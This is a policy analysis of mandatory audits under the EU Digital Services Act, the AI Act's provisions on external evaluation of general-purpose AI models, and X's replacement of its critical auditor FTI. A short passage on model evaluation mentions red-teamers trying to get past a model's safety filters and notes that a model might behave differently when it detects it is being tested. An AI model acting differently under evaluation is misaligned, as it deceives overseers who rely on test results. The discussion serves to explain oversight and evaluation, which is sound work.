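# Mandatory audits of online platforms and external evaluation of general-purpose AI models

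## What the two EU laws require and what outside checks can show

In an independent audit, an outside body examines a company and writes a conclusion that other people can use. Governments have long required audits of company accounts. The European Union extended the idea to online services with the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law that requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly outside audit of their compliance. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind products such as ChatGPT. It requires companies to test the most capable of these models but leaves open whether outsiders take part, and it has no audit requirement like the DSA's for any of them.

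American legislators have begun to write audits of AI developers into laws and bills, so the European platform audits are a useful precedent. Whether they support or weaken the case for auditing AI developers depends partly on what platform auditors must check and what any outside check can reveal.

### The yearly platform audit

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them as very large online platforms or search engines. The law firm Slaughter and May put the total at 28 after the August 2026 designations. Article 34 requires the companies behind these services to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that the services' design or use creates. These are risks of large-scale harm, such as the spread of illegal content, damage to elections and fundamental rights, or harm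 to minors and people's health. Article 35 requires the companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks.

Article 37, in the text that the Council of the EU adopted, also requires a platform to undergo an audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor assesses compliance with all the duties in the law's third chapter, which include handling user complaints and meeting the requirements of Articles 34 and 35. The audit also covers any commitments the platform has made under codes of conduct or crisis protocols. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer the auditor's questions and refrain from influencing the audit.

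Several conditions protect the auditor's independence. In the 12 months before the audit, the firm may not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit, and it must commit to selling none for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. The firm also needs proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics.

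Under these rules, the platform still chooses the auditor, agrees the contract and pays the bill. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed rules for these audits, also makes the platform responsible for checking beforehand whether the firm is independent and competent enough. A firm that already audits the platform's financial accounts remains eligible. The ban on result-dependent fees stops the platform from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still has an incentive to please the platform in order to win next year's contract.

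The auditor's report gives a conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" also means it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or suggests improvements that would not change the conclusion. "Negative" means it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the DSA's obligations negative, so a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails twenty, and readers need the individual conclusions to tell them apart. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, the report must explain why, in what auditors call a disclaimer of opinion.

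An audit opinion other than "positive" comes with recommendations and a timetable. The platform has one month to adopt an audit implementation report, which sets out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the platform must publish it along with the implementation report, the risk assessment and the mitigation measures. It may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public versions, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the complete ones. A negative opinion carries no penalty of its own. The Commission treats the audits as one source of information among several and can investigate a platform even after a positive opinion.

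### How the auditor has to work

The auditor must reach its conclusions with "reasonable assurance", which the European Commission defines as a high but not absolute level. The auditor begins by estimating the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, which has three parts. Inherent risk comes from the service and its setting. For example, a video app popular with children is more likely to break the rules on minors than a hotel booking site. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks let an error through. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor overlooks that error. If the service is risky and its internal checks are weak, the auditor must examine it more thoroughly to lower the detection risk.

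The rules do not fully settle how deeply the auditor must investigate. It must always test the platform's internal controls, the procedures by which the company monitors its own compliance, and analyse the evidence on each duty. It must directly test whether the platform meets a duty, including by testing its algorithms, only where it has "reasonable doubts" or considers such tests necessary. Doubts may arise from the auditor's own scepticism, from outside signs such as regulators' reports, or from events during the audit. The preamble to the rules goes further, mentioning experiments in simulated environments, automated collection of data from the live service, and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). It also covers chat functions built on large language models, for which the auditor should first examine the company's controls and then choose tests based on how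 robust those controls are.

The rules on audit criteria have caused more argument. Before the audit, the platform hands over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor bases its criteria on that information. Facebook, for example, interpreted "without undue delay" in one provision as 72 hours. An auditor could check whether Facebook keeps to 72 hours, or whether 72 hours is fast enough to satisfy the law. Daniel Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that a platform's benchmarks can supply the metric but cannot settle what the law means, because the auditor would otherwise measure compliance with the platform's interpretation. Article 37 supports this reading, since it calls for an assessment of compliance with the DSA's own obligations. The Commission's rules make this less clear, because their preamble recommends "positive with comments",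 which is still a pass, when a platform meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has misgivings about them.

The rules for auditing compliance with Articles 34 and 35 require the auditor to analyse whether the platform identified its risks diligently, how it judged their probability and severity, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor must also analyse whether the mitigation measures are effective, and compare how the platform addressed the risks before and after it introduced those measures. An auditor could hardly judge effectiveness or make that comparison from a company's procedures alone. However, Holznagel points out that most of the remaining detail in the rules concerns how the platform carried out its assessment, which could encourage an auditor to examine only the procedure.

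### What the AI Act leaves open

The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but there it means a large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of these models must notify the Commission and have had further obligations since 2 August 2025.

Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk four main duties. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, from development to use. They must document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. They must also keep the model and its physical infrastructure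 adequately secure against cyberattack. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley describes its changes as targeted and says they include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems and new prohibited practices.

Article 55 does not specify who runs the evaluations. Only the preamble addresses this, in *Recital 114*, which in the European Commission's online text refers to adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A recital helps courts and regulators interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, and a developer can satisfy this one's wording by having its own staff run every test.

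Taken alone, the Act more or less leaves external evaluation optional. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted during the drafting of the EU's code of practice that the Act did not provide for external audits. But Article 55 lets providers rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that carries a presumption of conformity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) serves this purpose, and it makes external evaluation the default for companies that sign it, with some exceptions. A company that neither signs the Code nor follows a harmonised standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which it might do without hiring an outside evaluator. The AI Office can also test a model itself under Article 92, whether or not the company signed the Code.

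So a developer may be able to choose whether to engage outsiders, and either choice has consequences. It does not face anything like the DSA's yearly opinion. The Code's external evaluators examine models, but they do not go through the developer's legal duties one by one and publish a conclusion on each.

ChatGPT is about to come under both laws. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the additional duties apply from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Under the Commission's audit rules, the first audit period starts four months after the designation notice, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start, so the first audit of ChatGPT should be complete by about the end of 2027.

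It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT that audit will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, while many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess under Article 34. They also argue that the design of the underlying model affects the information people receive through search, which would bring at least part of the model into the risk assessment. Even on that broad reading, the auditor would examine how OpenAI manages the risks of a service rather than thoroughly test what the model can do.

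### Three kinds of outside check

People use "audit" loosely for at least three activities. A compliance audit checks whether a company did what a law, or its own published policy, requires. A model evaluation tests what the AI model can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards hold. In an adequacy assessment, an outsider judges whether the company's safety policy would reduce the risk enough if the company followed it.

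A hypothetical example illustrates the differences. A developer claims that its new model gives no serious help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon. Its published policy defines serious help as substantially increasing the chance that a person without specialist training would succeed. Staff must test every model before release, and a safety committee must approve the results. A model that gives serious help may go on sale only with filters that block dangerous answers.

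A compliance auditor would start from the policy and look for evidence that the developer followed it. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes the techniques, which the first DSA auditors took from financial auditing through an international assurance standard, ISAE 3000. For the imaginary developer, inspection would mean reading the test records and the committee's minutes, observation watching staff carry out a test, and inquiry interviewing the people responsible. For confirmation, the auditor might ask an outside laboratory whether the results it sent to the developer match those in the file. For re-performance, the auditor would repeat part of the work, for instance by scoring a sample of the model's answers again.

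This kind of audit could reveal serious failings. An auditor might find that staff tested an early version of the model and the company released a later one, that the committee met after the launch, or that someone moved the threshold after seeing the results. Outsiders with access only to the finished model would be unlikely to discover any of this. But if the policy calls for a weak test and staff ran it properly, the auditor has no breach to report, so a dangerous model could still receive a positive audit opinion.

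Audit findings can also become outdated. Solarova and colleagues argue that traditional audit techniques suit fairly static systems such as ledgers and approval procedures, where a control keeps working unless someone deliberately changes it. They study recommender systems, which respond to each user and keep changing. The same concern applies to an AI model that its developer updates or connects to new tools after the audit.

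Model evaluators would test the model directly. They might have biologists question it and grade the answers, or run a trial comparing novices who plan laboratory work with the model's help to novices who have only ordinary internet access. They could also try to get past the filters, and test a version without filters to learn what the filters block. If the novices with the model did much better, or if a simple trick defeated the filters, that would cast serious doubt on the developer's claim, even if the developer kept good records.

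A test that finds no failures would prove less. If the filters fail on one attempt in 1,000, a team that makes 300 independent attempts has about a 74% chance of seeing no failure, and a team that makes 3,000 still has about a 5% chance. Good testers search for weak points instead of sampling at random, which helps, but they can only report on the methods they tried. The model might also behave differently if it picks up signs that it is being tested. Even good evaluators cannot learn by questioning a model whether the safety committee ever met, or whether a thief could copy the model and run it without filters.

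An adequacy assessor would judge whether the policy as written is good enough. The assessor might object that "substantial increase" is not quantified, or that the tests consist of written exam questions when the practical difficulty lies in laboratory work. The policy might also require tests before release but not after a major update, or fail to address theft. An assessor can raise such objections even before the model exists. But because the assessor examines only the document, the assessment would not reveal whether the developer follows the policy.

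There is also no neutral way to decide how much risk reduction is enough. Two competent assessors could agree on every fact about the imaginary policy and still disagree about whether to accept it, unless a legislature or regulator had first set a level of acceptable risk. The DSA has the same problem. Its audits are formally compliance audits, but Article 35 requires a platform's measures to be effective, so the auditor has to judge whether they are adequate before deciding whether the platform complied. The law gives no figure for how effective they must be.

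The three checks can also give results that appear to conflict. Suppose the auditor confirms that the developer fully followed its policy, and evaluators then find that the model gives novices real help with a stage of the work that the developer's tests left out. Both findings can be correct. The developer's claim about the model was false because its list of tests was incomplete, and nobody had asked an outsider to judge that list.

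## The first rounds of platform audits under the Digital Services Act

Nineteen services, including Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Amazon, Booking.com and Wikipedia, published the first DSA audit reports in November and December 2024. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits. The consultancy FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller firm, audited Wikipedia.

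Scott (2024), in *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, reports that every service except Wikipedia received a negative overall opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) gives a slightly different count because it includes two services whose auditors gave no overall opinion. A single failed duty is enough for a negative overall opinion, and most platforms passed on most duties. According to Scott, platforms complied with more than 85% of the law's requirements on average.

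The 85% figure is easy to overinterpret. It gives every duty equal weight, so providing a contact point for the authorities counts as much as reducing the risk of harm to children. It also leaves out many duties. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* splits the law into 178 obligations, of which an average of 109 fell outside the scope of each audit. Some of those bind regulators, and others apply only to certain kinds of service. That left about 70 duties for a typical audit, and the auditor reached no conclusion on some of them.

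### Opinions on systemic risk

Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* compares all nineteen audits on Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and mitigate their systemic risks. X was the only service with a negative conclusion on either article. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers of opinion. The other fourteen services appear to have passed, many with comments.

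Platforms passed most consistently on Article 34(3), which requires them to keep the documents behind their risk assessments. An auditor can largely check this by asking to see the documents. It takes far more work to find out whether a platform has identified its risks properly or whether its mitigation measures succeed, and Albert found that auditors mostly checked procedure instead. They checked whether the platform had a documented process for assessing risks, had linked each risk to a measure, and had paperwork that broadly matched the law's formal requirements.

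Besides the yearly risk assessment, Article 34 requires an extra one before a platform launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress (KPMG), Booking.com (Deloitte) and Google Search (EY) all recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out this extra assessment, and training to help staff recognise such cases. They did not suggest that the company should have assessed a particular feature before launching it, since they would first have had to decide how large an impact is critical. A platform could follow their advice without making users any safer, by writing a clear policy with a threshold so high that no launch ever met it.

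EY's audit of YouTube was more detailed but had a similar limit. In Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), which covers the nine months to the end of May 2024, EY said it had inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasoning that YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk. Holznagel could not tell from the report whether EY had questioned those criteria or formed its own view of the risks. If YouTube had used a scale that made serious risks look minor, an auditor could have inspected the scale, confirmed that staff applied it, and missed the problem.

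EY also compared YouTube's public description of its recommender system, which selects videos for each user, with the system's code and documentation. The main parameters matched. The comparison helps check whether YouTube describes its system accurately, but it does not show whether the system steers children towards harmful videos. EY declined to give any assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", explaining that algorithms may not work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel sees these risks as a reason to investigate the algorithms. He found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn.

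Screen-time tools show why it matters whether anyone tests that platforms' measures work. YouTube offers time limits and similar tools, and its risk assessment considers how its design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* points out that the assessment does not cover whether the tools reduce that risk. Documents released in American litigation show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to have little effect on harmful use by minors. Neither TikTok's first risk assessment nor the audit of it considered how effective its daily limit was.

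KPMG found that auditors used substantive testing, alone or combined with tests of internal controls, for 79.5% of the audit work. Substantive testing means examining evidence on the duty itself without relying on the company's own checks. This figure can be consistent with auditors having checked only procedure, because the duty under Article 34 is to carry out a risk assessment. An auditor who reads the assessment closely has tested that duty substantively, even without measuring any of the risks in it.

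### The dispute over disclaimers

The four disclaimers on systemic risk followed guidance from the European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. In a position paper, the group advised auditors that they should in many cases give no conclusion on a duty if the Commission was already investigating the platform's compliance with it. The group also published a template for audit reports that included wording for disclaimers. KPMG found that most auditors followed the template.

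As a result, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, which covered the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, the protection of minors, manipulative design and much of the system for reporting illegal content. KPMG left out six for TikTok. Nine of the nineteen services had more than one disclaimer, though investigations did not cause all of them. Zalando's auditor, for instance, could not test a duty on out-of-court disputes because the Commission had not yet published its list of dispute bodies.

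The firms' stated reason is that they lack evidence. EY wrote in its Facebook report that the Commission's investigations might produce "potentially significant contrary evidence" about whether the platform complied. EY had not seen that evidence, so it argued that it could not gather enough to form an opinion. Albert suspects that the firms also worry about liability, because a clear opinion might later clash with the Commission's decision and could expose the auditor to a legal or professional challenge. Such a clash is possible. FTI, which did not follow the guidance, concluded that X gave researchers the access to public data that the law requires, although the Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary view.

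Holznagel argues that the law does not permit these gaps, because Article 37 requires the auditor to assess compliance and has no exception for duties under investigation. He also considers defences the firms might have raised. Secrecy does not justify skipping the audit, because the platform can remove sensitive evidence from the public version of the report. A platform's refusal to cooperate might justify a disclaimer, but EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully and placed no limits on the auditor's work. Holznagel notes that companies have only limited protection against self-incrimination and that the auditors did not raise the point.

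The Commission's audit rules also seem to support Holznagel, who counts the opening of an investigation among the outside signs that should give an auditor reasonable doubts. On that reading, an auditor should respond to an investigation by testing more, but the firms treated it as a reason to reach no conclusion.

The firms have a reasonable case for withholding a positive conclusion, since an auditor who promises a high level of assurance should hesitate to clear a platform when the regulator may hold evidence of a breach. The same argument seems weaker as a reason not to report a breach the auditor has found itself, because unseen evidence of other failings would hardly weaken that finding. The Commission might interpret the law more leniently than the auditor, but an auditor takes that risk with any duty the Commission has not yet ruled on. FTI took it when it issued its negative conclusions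 on X's handling of systemic risk during an open investigation.

KPMG, AliExpress's first auditor, disclaimed an opinion on the company's duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. In June 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that AliExpress had underestimated the risk from illegal products because its risk assessments ignored how few resources it gave to moderation (Eunews, 2025). In July 2026, the Commission fined the company €550 million for failing to carry out these duties properly. Traders could also evade AliExpress's product checks by listing goods in the wrong category, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record 550 million* (2026).

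The second case concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission faults both Meta's assessment of the risk and its measures against it, and says the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the findings. EY had given no conclusion on these duties for either service in the first round of audits.

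The auditors might not have found the same failings, because the Commission has its own investigative powers and spent years on both cases. But ignoring the number of moderators in a risk assessment seems like an error an auditor could find by comparing the assessment with the company's staffing records.

### The second and third rounds

The second full round followed in late November 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports. Temu and the pornography site XNXX also had to be audited but had not published a report by December 2025. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Stripchat, another pornography site, received the only fully positive opinion. Facebook and Instagram again received no overall opinion because of the Commission's investigations.

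The share of positive opinions without comments on individual duties rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, and the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. These percentages exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. The results were weaker on systemic risk, where only 30% to 41% of all audited services received a positive opinion without comments. Among services whose auditors reached a conclusion, the share was at most about half.

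| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how factors such as recommender systems affect them (Article 34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Mitigate the risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The last column comes to about four services per duty, the same as in the first round. KPMG attributes the gaps to open investigations into social media platforms. By then, X had replaced FTI with BDO, which followed the group's guidance.

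KPMG, one of the main auditors, describes the overall trend as a steady improvement. It is in effect judging its own industry's results, and its figures are counts of auditors' opinions, not measures of what platforms did. Fewer negative opinions could mean that platforms complied better or that auditors became more lenient. The group of audited services also changed, with four newcomers in the second round.

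Some results changed sharply in both directions, which the average does not show. The share of negative opinions on the duty to keep a public archive of advertisements fell from roughly 63% to 19%. The share rose from 15% to 43% for the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge it. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in the first round but had the highest share of them in the second.

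KPMG found that most platforms had general frameworks for assessing systemic risks, but auditors still wanted better documentation, particularly of how platforms assess new products and features. The first auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search had raised much the same issue a year earlier. KPMG also noted that platforms often failed to link their mitigations to measurable controls, which makes it hard to tell whether the mitigations work.

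The third round is still coming out. Scott and Jahangir (2026) wrote on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that some companies had yet to publish. They found that most companies now compare their protections for children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, which gives auditors a more detailed standard for that duty.

FTI's audit of Pornhub shows that an auditor can judge the substance of a client's decisions. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but Pornhub has not changed its policy.

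### What the audits have achieved

Disclosure is the first point in the audits' favour. The Knight-Georgetown Institute sharply criticises the first round but still calls the new risk assessments an important step towards transparency. Scott found the audits more useful than the assessments, which mostly repeated the companies' published policies. The audits covered the law article by article and gave regulators a baseline for later years.

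The audits also revealed some of the private standards that companies use to interpret the law. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's audit showed that the company counts a user as a frequent offender at seven infringements in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours within a geographical area. Holznagel considers this surprisingly generous. Outsiders could hardly debate the threshold before they knew what it was. Deloitte found that platforms interpreted the law's terms in quite different ways, which gives the Commission a list of terms it may need to define.

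Auditors also found specific failures. Facebook and Instagram had misreported how many accounts they suspended for illegal content. TikTok had not clearly explained in its terms how users could change the way its recommender system selects videos. Apple had been too slow to remove apps from its store after they failed its verification process. Scott writes that the companies agreed to change their procedures to fix these problems. But X refused to carry out its auditor's recommendations on systemic risk.

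Repairs of this kind probably explain some of the improvement in the second round. Negative opinions on the duty to give users reasons for moderation decisions, for example, fell from 26% to 5%, and those on recommender systems disappeared. The audits may have helped, since platforms must respond publicly to their auditors' recommendations. But the platforms were also in their second year under the law and facing investigations, so it is hard to say how much the audits contributed. KPMG, which might be expected to emphasise the benefits, found limited evidence that the repairs to content moderation would last.

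The evidence of benefits is weakest on systemic risk. The Knight-Georgetown Institute concluded that the first assessments and audits provided no new information about the platforms' risks or how well the measures against them worked. Platforms have since improved how they document their assessments, which may make risks easier to manage but does not show that fewer users are being harmed.

### How the Commission has responded

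The Commission's audit rules gave auditors "a special role" in assessing compliance early on, but the Commission has said little publicly about how well they have performed that role. Albert wrote in December 2025 that the Commission had not formally addressed the disclaimers, which in effect allowed auditors to keep withholding conclusions.

The Commission and national regulators published an overview of systemic risks in late 2025, after studying the first assessments and audits. Scott (2025) explains in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that they mostly summarised what companies and outside groups had reported, and stressed that the document did not set enforcement priorities. They also acknowledged that future overviews would need more information from sources other than the platforms. An audit system that worked well would have supplied at least some of that information.

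The Commission has relied more visibly on its own investigations than on the audits. By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information by the second round of audits and opened 15 investigations as a result. Systemic risk was the most common subject of the requests. When the Commission announced its findings on Meta's scam advertisements, it listed outside evidence, internal responses, Meta's replies to its requests and complaints passed on by national regulators. It did not mention the audits, although it may have consulted them.

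The Commission added a further outside check for AliExpress, which made several binding commitments in 2025 to settle other parts of the investigation. According to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*, AliExpress must report regularly on these commitments to an independent monitoring trustee, who gives the Commission an assessment. The company must also monitor its own progress and make the results available for its DSA audits. The trustee's task is narrower than the yearly auditor's, covering only these commitments over five years.

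The European Commission is now evaluating the DSA as a whole and aims to finish by November 2027. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, dated 4 December 2026, lists several provisions that the Commission will examine, including complaint handling, out-of-court disputes and codes of conduct, but not independent audits. The list is not exhaustive, however, and auditors, platforms and their critics can submit evidence until 22 January 2027.

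## How X replaced a critical auditor

FTI Consulting, the only auditor in the first round to fail a platform on systemic risk, started its audit of X on 17 March 2024. Three months earlier, the European Commission had opened formal proceedings against X over several duties, including those on systemic risk.

### What FTI found

FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024) covers the year to 23 August 2024. FTI passed X, with comments, on the general duty in Article 34(1) to identify and assess systemic risks. It found X's approach logical and mainly criticised the company for finishing its first assessment late. But FTI reached a negative conclusion on the more specific duty in Article 34(2), which requires a platform to consider how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and data practices influence each risk.

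X's assessment did not make clear whether the company had considered its recommender systems for each risk. FTI recommended a full assessment of every recommender system. It also wanted X to state when a system was a source of risk and when X was relying on it as a safeguard, and to measure how well the safeguards worked. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its data practices, but FTI never saw the document.

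FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under the policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but limits how widely they spread. FTI argued that leaving the posts up creates a risk and limiting their spread reduces it, so X should have assessed both effects.

When X assessed illegal sales, it listed five risks and five safeguards, then halved its risk score without linking any safeguard to a particular risk or estimating how much each would help. FTI found little or no logic behind such reductions in many parts of the assessment.

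FTI also reached a negative conclusion on Article 35, the duty to reduce the risks. X judged its safeguards by the amount of harmful content that users reported after its own systems had missed it. FTI found no other measure, so X could not confirm that its safeguards were reducing risks as intended. X also relied on users to state their own age, a check that children can easily get around.

FTI asked several times for the documents behind the risk assessment but did not receive them, so it gave no conclusion on whether X had kept them. It also could not interview some of the experts it needed for its work on Article 35, and X redacted part of the evidence. FTI had a legal right to the data but could do little more than record what was missing.

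FTI's conclusions were harsher than those of other auditors, but its methods were similar. It read documents and interviewed staff but did not measure whether X's recommender systems spread illegal or harmful posts. X could have followed much of FTI's advice on Article 34(2) by writing a better risk assessment. Holznagel, who considers FTI more ambitious than its competitors, also points out that X may simply have complied less than other platforms.

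FTI was lenient in places. It wrote that X's late risk assessment had made the company non-compliant with Article 34(1), yet it concluded "positive with comments", which counts as a pass. It reached the same conclusion on a duty concerning records of removed advertisements, even though it had written that it had to find X's solution non-compliant.

### X's reply and the second audit

X responded to FTI in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). According to Albert, X declined to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk because the Commission was still investigating, the scope and meaning of the duties were uncertain, and FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision.

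These reasons are less convincing as grounds for not assessing each recommender system than they would be for refusing an expensive redesign of the service. Article 34(2) mentions recommender systems by name, and the Commission was unlikely to decide that X could ignore them. X also applied its reasons selectively. In the same month, it defended itself against the Commission by citing FTI's positive conclusion on another duty, although that conclusion could equally conflict with the Commission's decision, and later did.

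For the second round, X hired BDO. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties. BDO found X compliant with 51 of them, in some cases with comments. Another 14 had not come up during the period, so BDO examined only how X had prepared for them. BDO gave no conclusion on the remaining ten, which were all under investigation and included the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

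BDO called its overall opinion "Negative (Qualified)" because of these ten gaps, and wrote that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments". Under the Commission's rules, however, missing conclusions do not make an overall opinion negative. FTI had found breaches and BDO had found none, but anyone comparing only the overall opinions would think X had failed in both years.

BDO said it lacked documents explaining the reasons and standards behind the Commission's proceedings. This is hard to accept for five of the ten duties, because the Commission had sent X detailed preliminary findings on deceptive design, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data in July 2024, and had given X the documents it cited. X could probably have shown BDO at least the findings, although confidentiality terms covered some of the file. BDO's explanation is more plausible for systemic risk,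 which the findings did not address.

X may have acted on some of FTI's criticism. X (2025) states in a summary that its 2025 risk assessment addresses recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and data practices. This statement alone does not show an improvement, because FTI had found that the first assessment also mentioned the required factors but did not analyse them properly. An auditor could have checked whether the analysis had improved, but BDO gave no conclusion on Article 34(2).

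### What the change of auditor proves

The DSA does not require a platform to keep the same auditor, so X was free to switch. Albert notes that some other EU audit rules require companies to rotate auditors to protect independence. Of the nineteen services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had switched. AliExpress's first auditor had given no conclusion on systemic risk, so a platform might switch for reasons other than a harsh verdict on its systemic-risk duties.

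Albert suspects that X chose BDO because it could expect the firm to withhold its conclusions, but the evidence for this motive is circumstantial. The timing fits, and BDO belongs to the industry group behind the guidance on disclaimers. However, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to the same group, and X would probably have got a similar result from any of them. X may also have changed auditors for ordinary reasons, such as the fee or doubts about the quality of FTI's work, or FTI may not have wanted to continue.

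The consequences are the same whatever X's motive was. X received negative conclusions, refused the recommendations, and a year later published an audit that reached no conclusion on the same duties, and it didn't need anyone's permission to do so. Other audit firms can also see that the only firm to fail a platform on systemic risk lost the client, which matters because the client chooses and pays the auditor.

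### The €120 million fine

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million. European Interest's *Digital Services Act* describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the law. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that the Commission based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches.

The Commission found three breaches. X misled users by giving a "verified" checkmark to paying accounts whose identity it had not verified. Its public archive of advertisements was hard to search and unreliable. X also obstructed researchers' access to public data. The decision did not cover X's duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the Commission was still investigating when Albert wrote later that month.

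| Duty | FTI (2024) | BDO (2025) | Commission (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | Positive with comments | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Consider factors such as recommender systems (Article 34(2)) | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Mitigate the risks (Article 35(1)) | Negative | No conclusion | Still investigating |
| Avoid deceptive design (Article 25(1)) | Negative | No conclusion | Breach |
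| Keep a public advertising archive (Article 39) | Positive, partly with comments | No conclusion | Breach |
| Give researchers access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Positive | No conclusion | Breach |

FTI had passed X on two of the three duties that the Commission found it had breached. It failed X on the third, but for a different reason from the Commission's. FTI criticised X for lacking a proper process to prevent manipulative design, although its own tests found nothing obviously deceptive. The Commission objected to the checkmark itself.

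FTI's conclusion on researchers' access to data seems particularly weak. FTI wrote that it was satisfied partly because no regulator had yet requested data, but platforms must give qualified researchers access to public data whether or not a regulator asks. FTI also reviewed some applications and saw no evidence that X had refused researchers unreasonably. The Commission, which interviewed researchers and examined how X handled applications, found that X interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly and provided too little data.

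The law requires platforms to let software query their advertising archives through a programming interface. FTI tried X's interface and got an error message, but still concluded that X complied overall. X cited this conclusion in its defence. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) rejects the argument on the grounds that the Commission need not accept an audit's outcome "at face-value". It adds that FTI's failed test was itself a sign of non-compliance.

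The Commission had plenty of other evidence. Its staff repeatedly tried the interface, which still did not work in February 2025. They also found that X's tool made users wait 200 seconds for a report that the system could deliver in 15. A researcher at a Paris institute searched the archive for advertisements that X had shown to French users, and found only 52% of one sample and 58% of another.

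So the Commission could probably have proved these breaches without any audit. But the case took almost two years, even though outsiders can test an advertising archive and see a checkmark. A systemic risk case depends more on internal records, such as how a company scored its risks and whether it tested its safeguards. The Commission can demand those records, and it later fined AliExpress in a case that did concern systemic risk. That fine is better evidence than the fine on X that enforcement can succeed without a useful audit. Both cases show that the Commission can eventually punish breaches, but a yearly audit could reveal them sooner and cover companies that the Commission is not investigating.

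Investigations can also limit what the public learns. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* reports that the Commission refused to give a journalist X's first risk assessment, citing its investigation and X's commercial interests. The Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, found that the refusal was maladministration. The same investigation was also a reason BDO withheld its conclusions about X.

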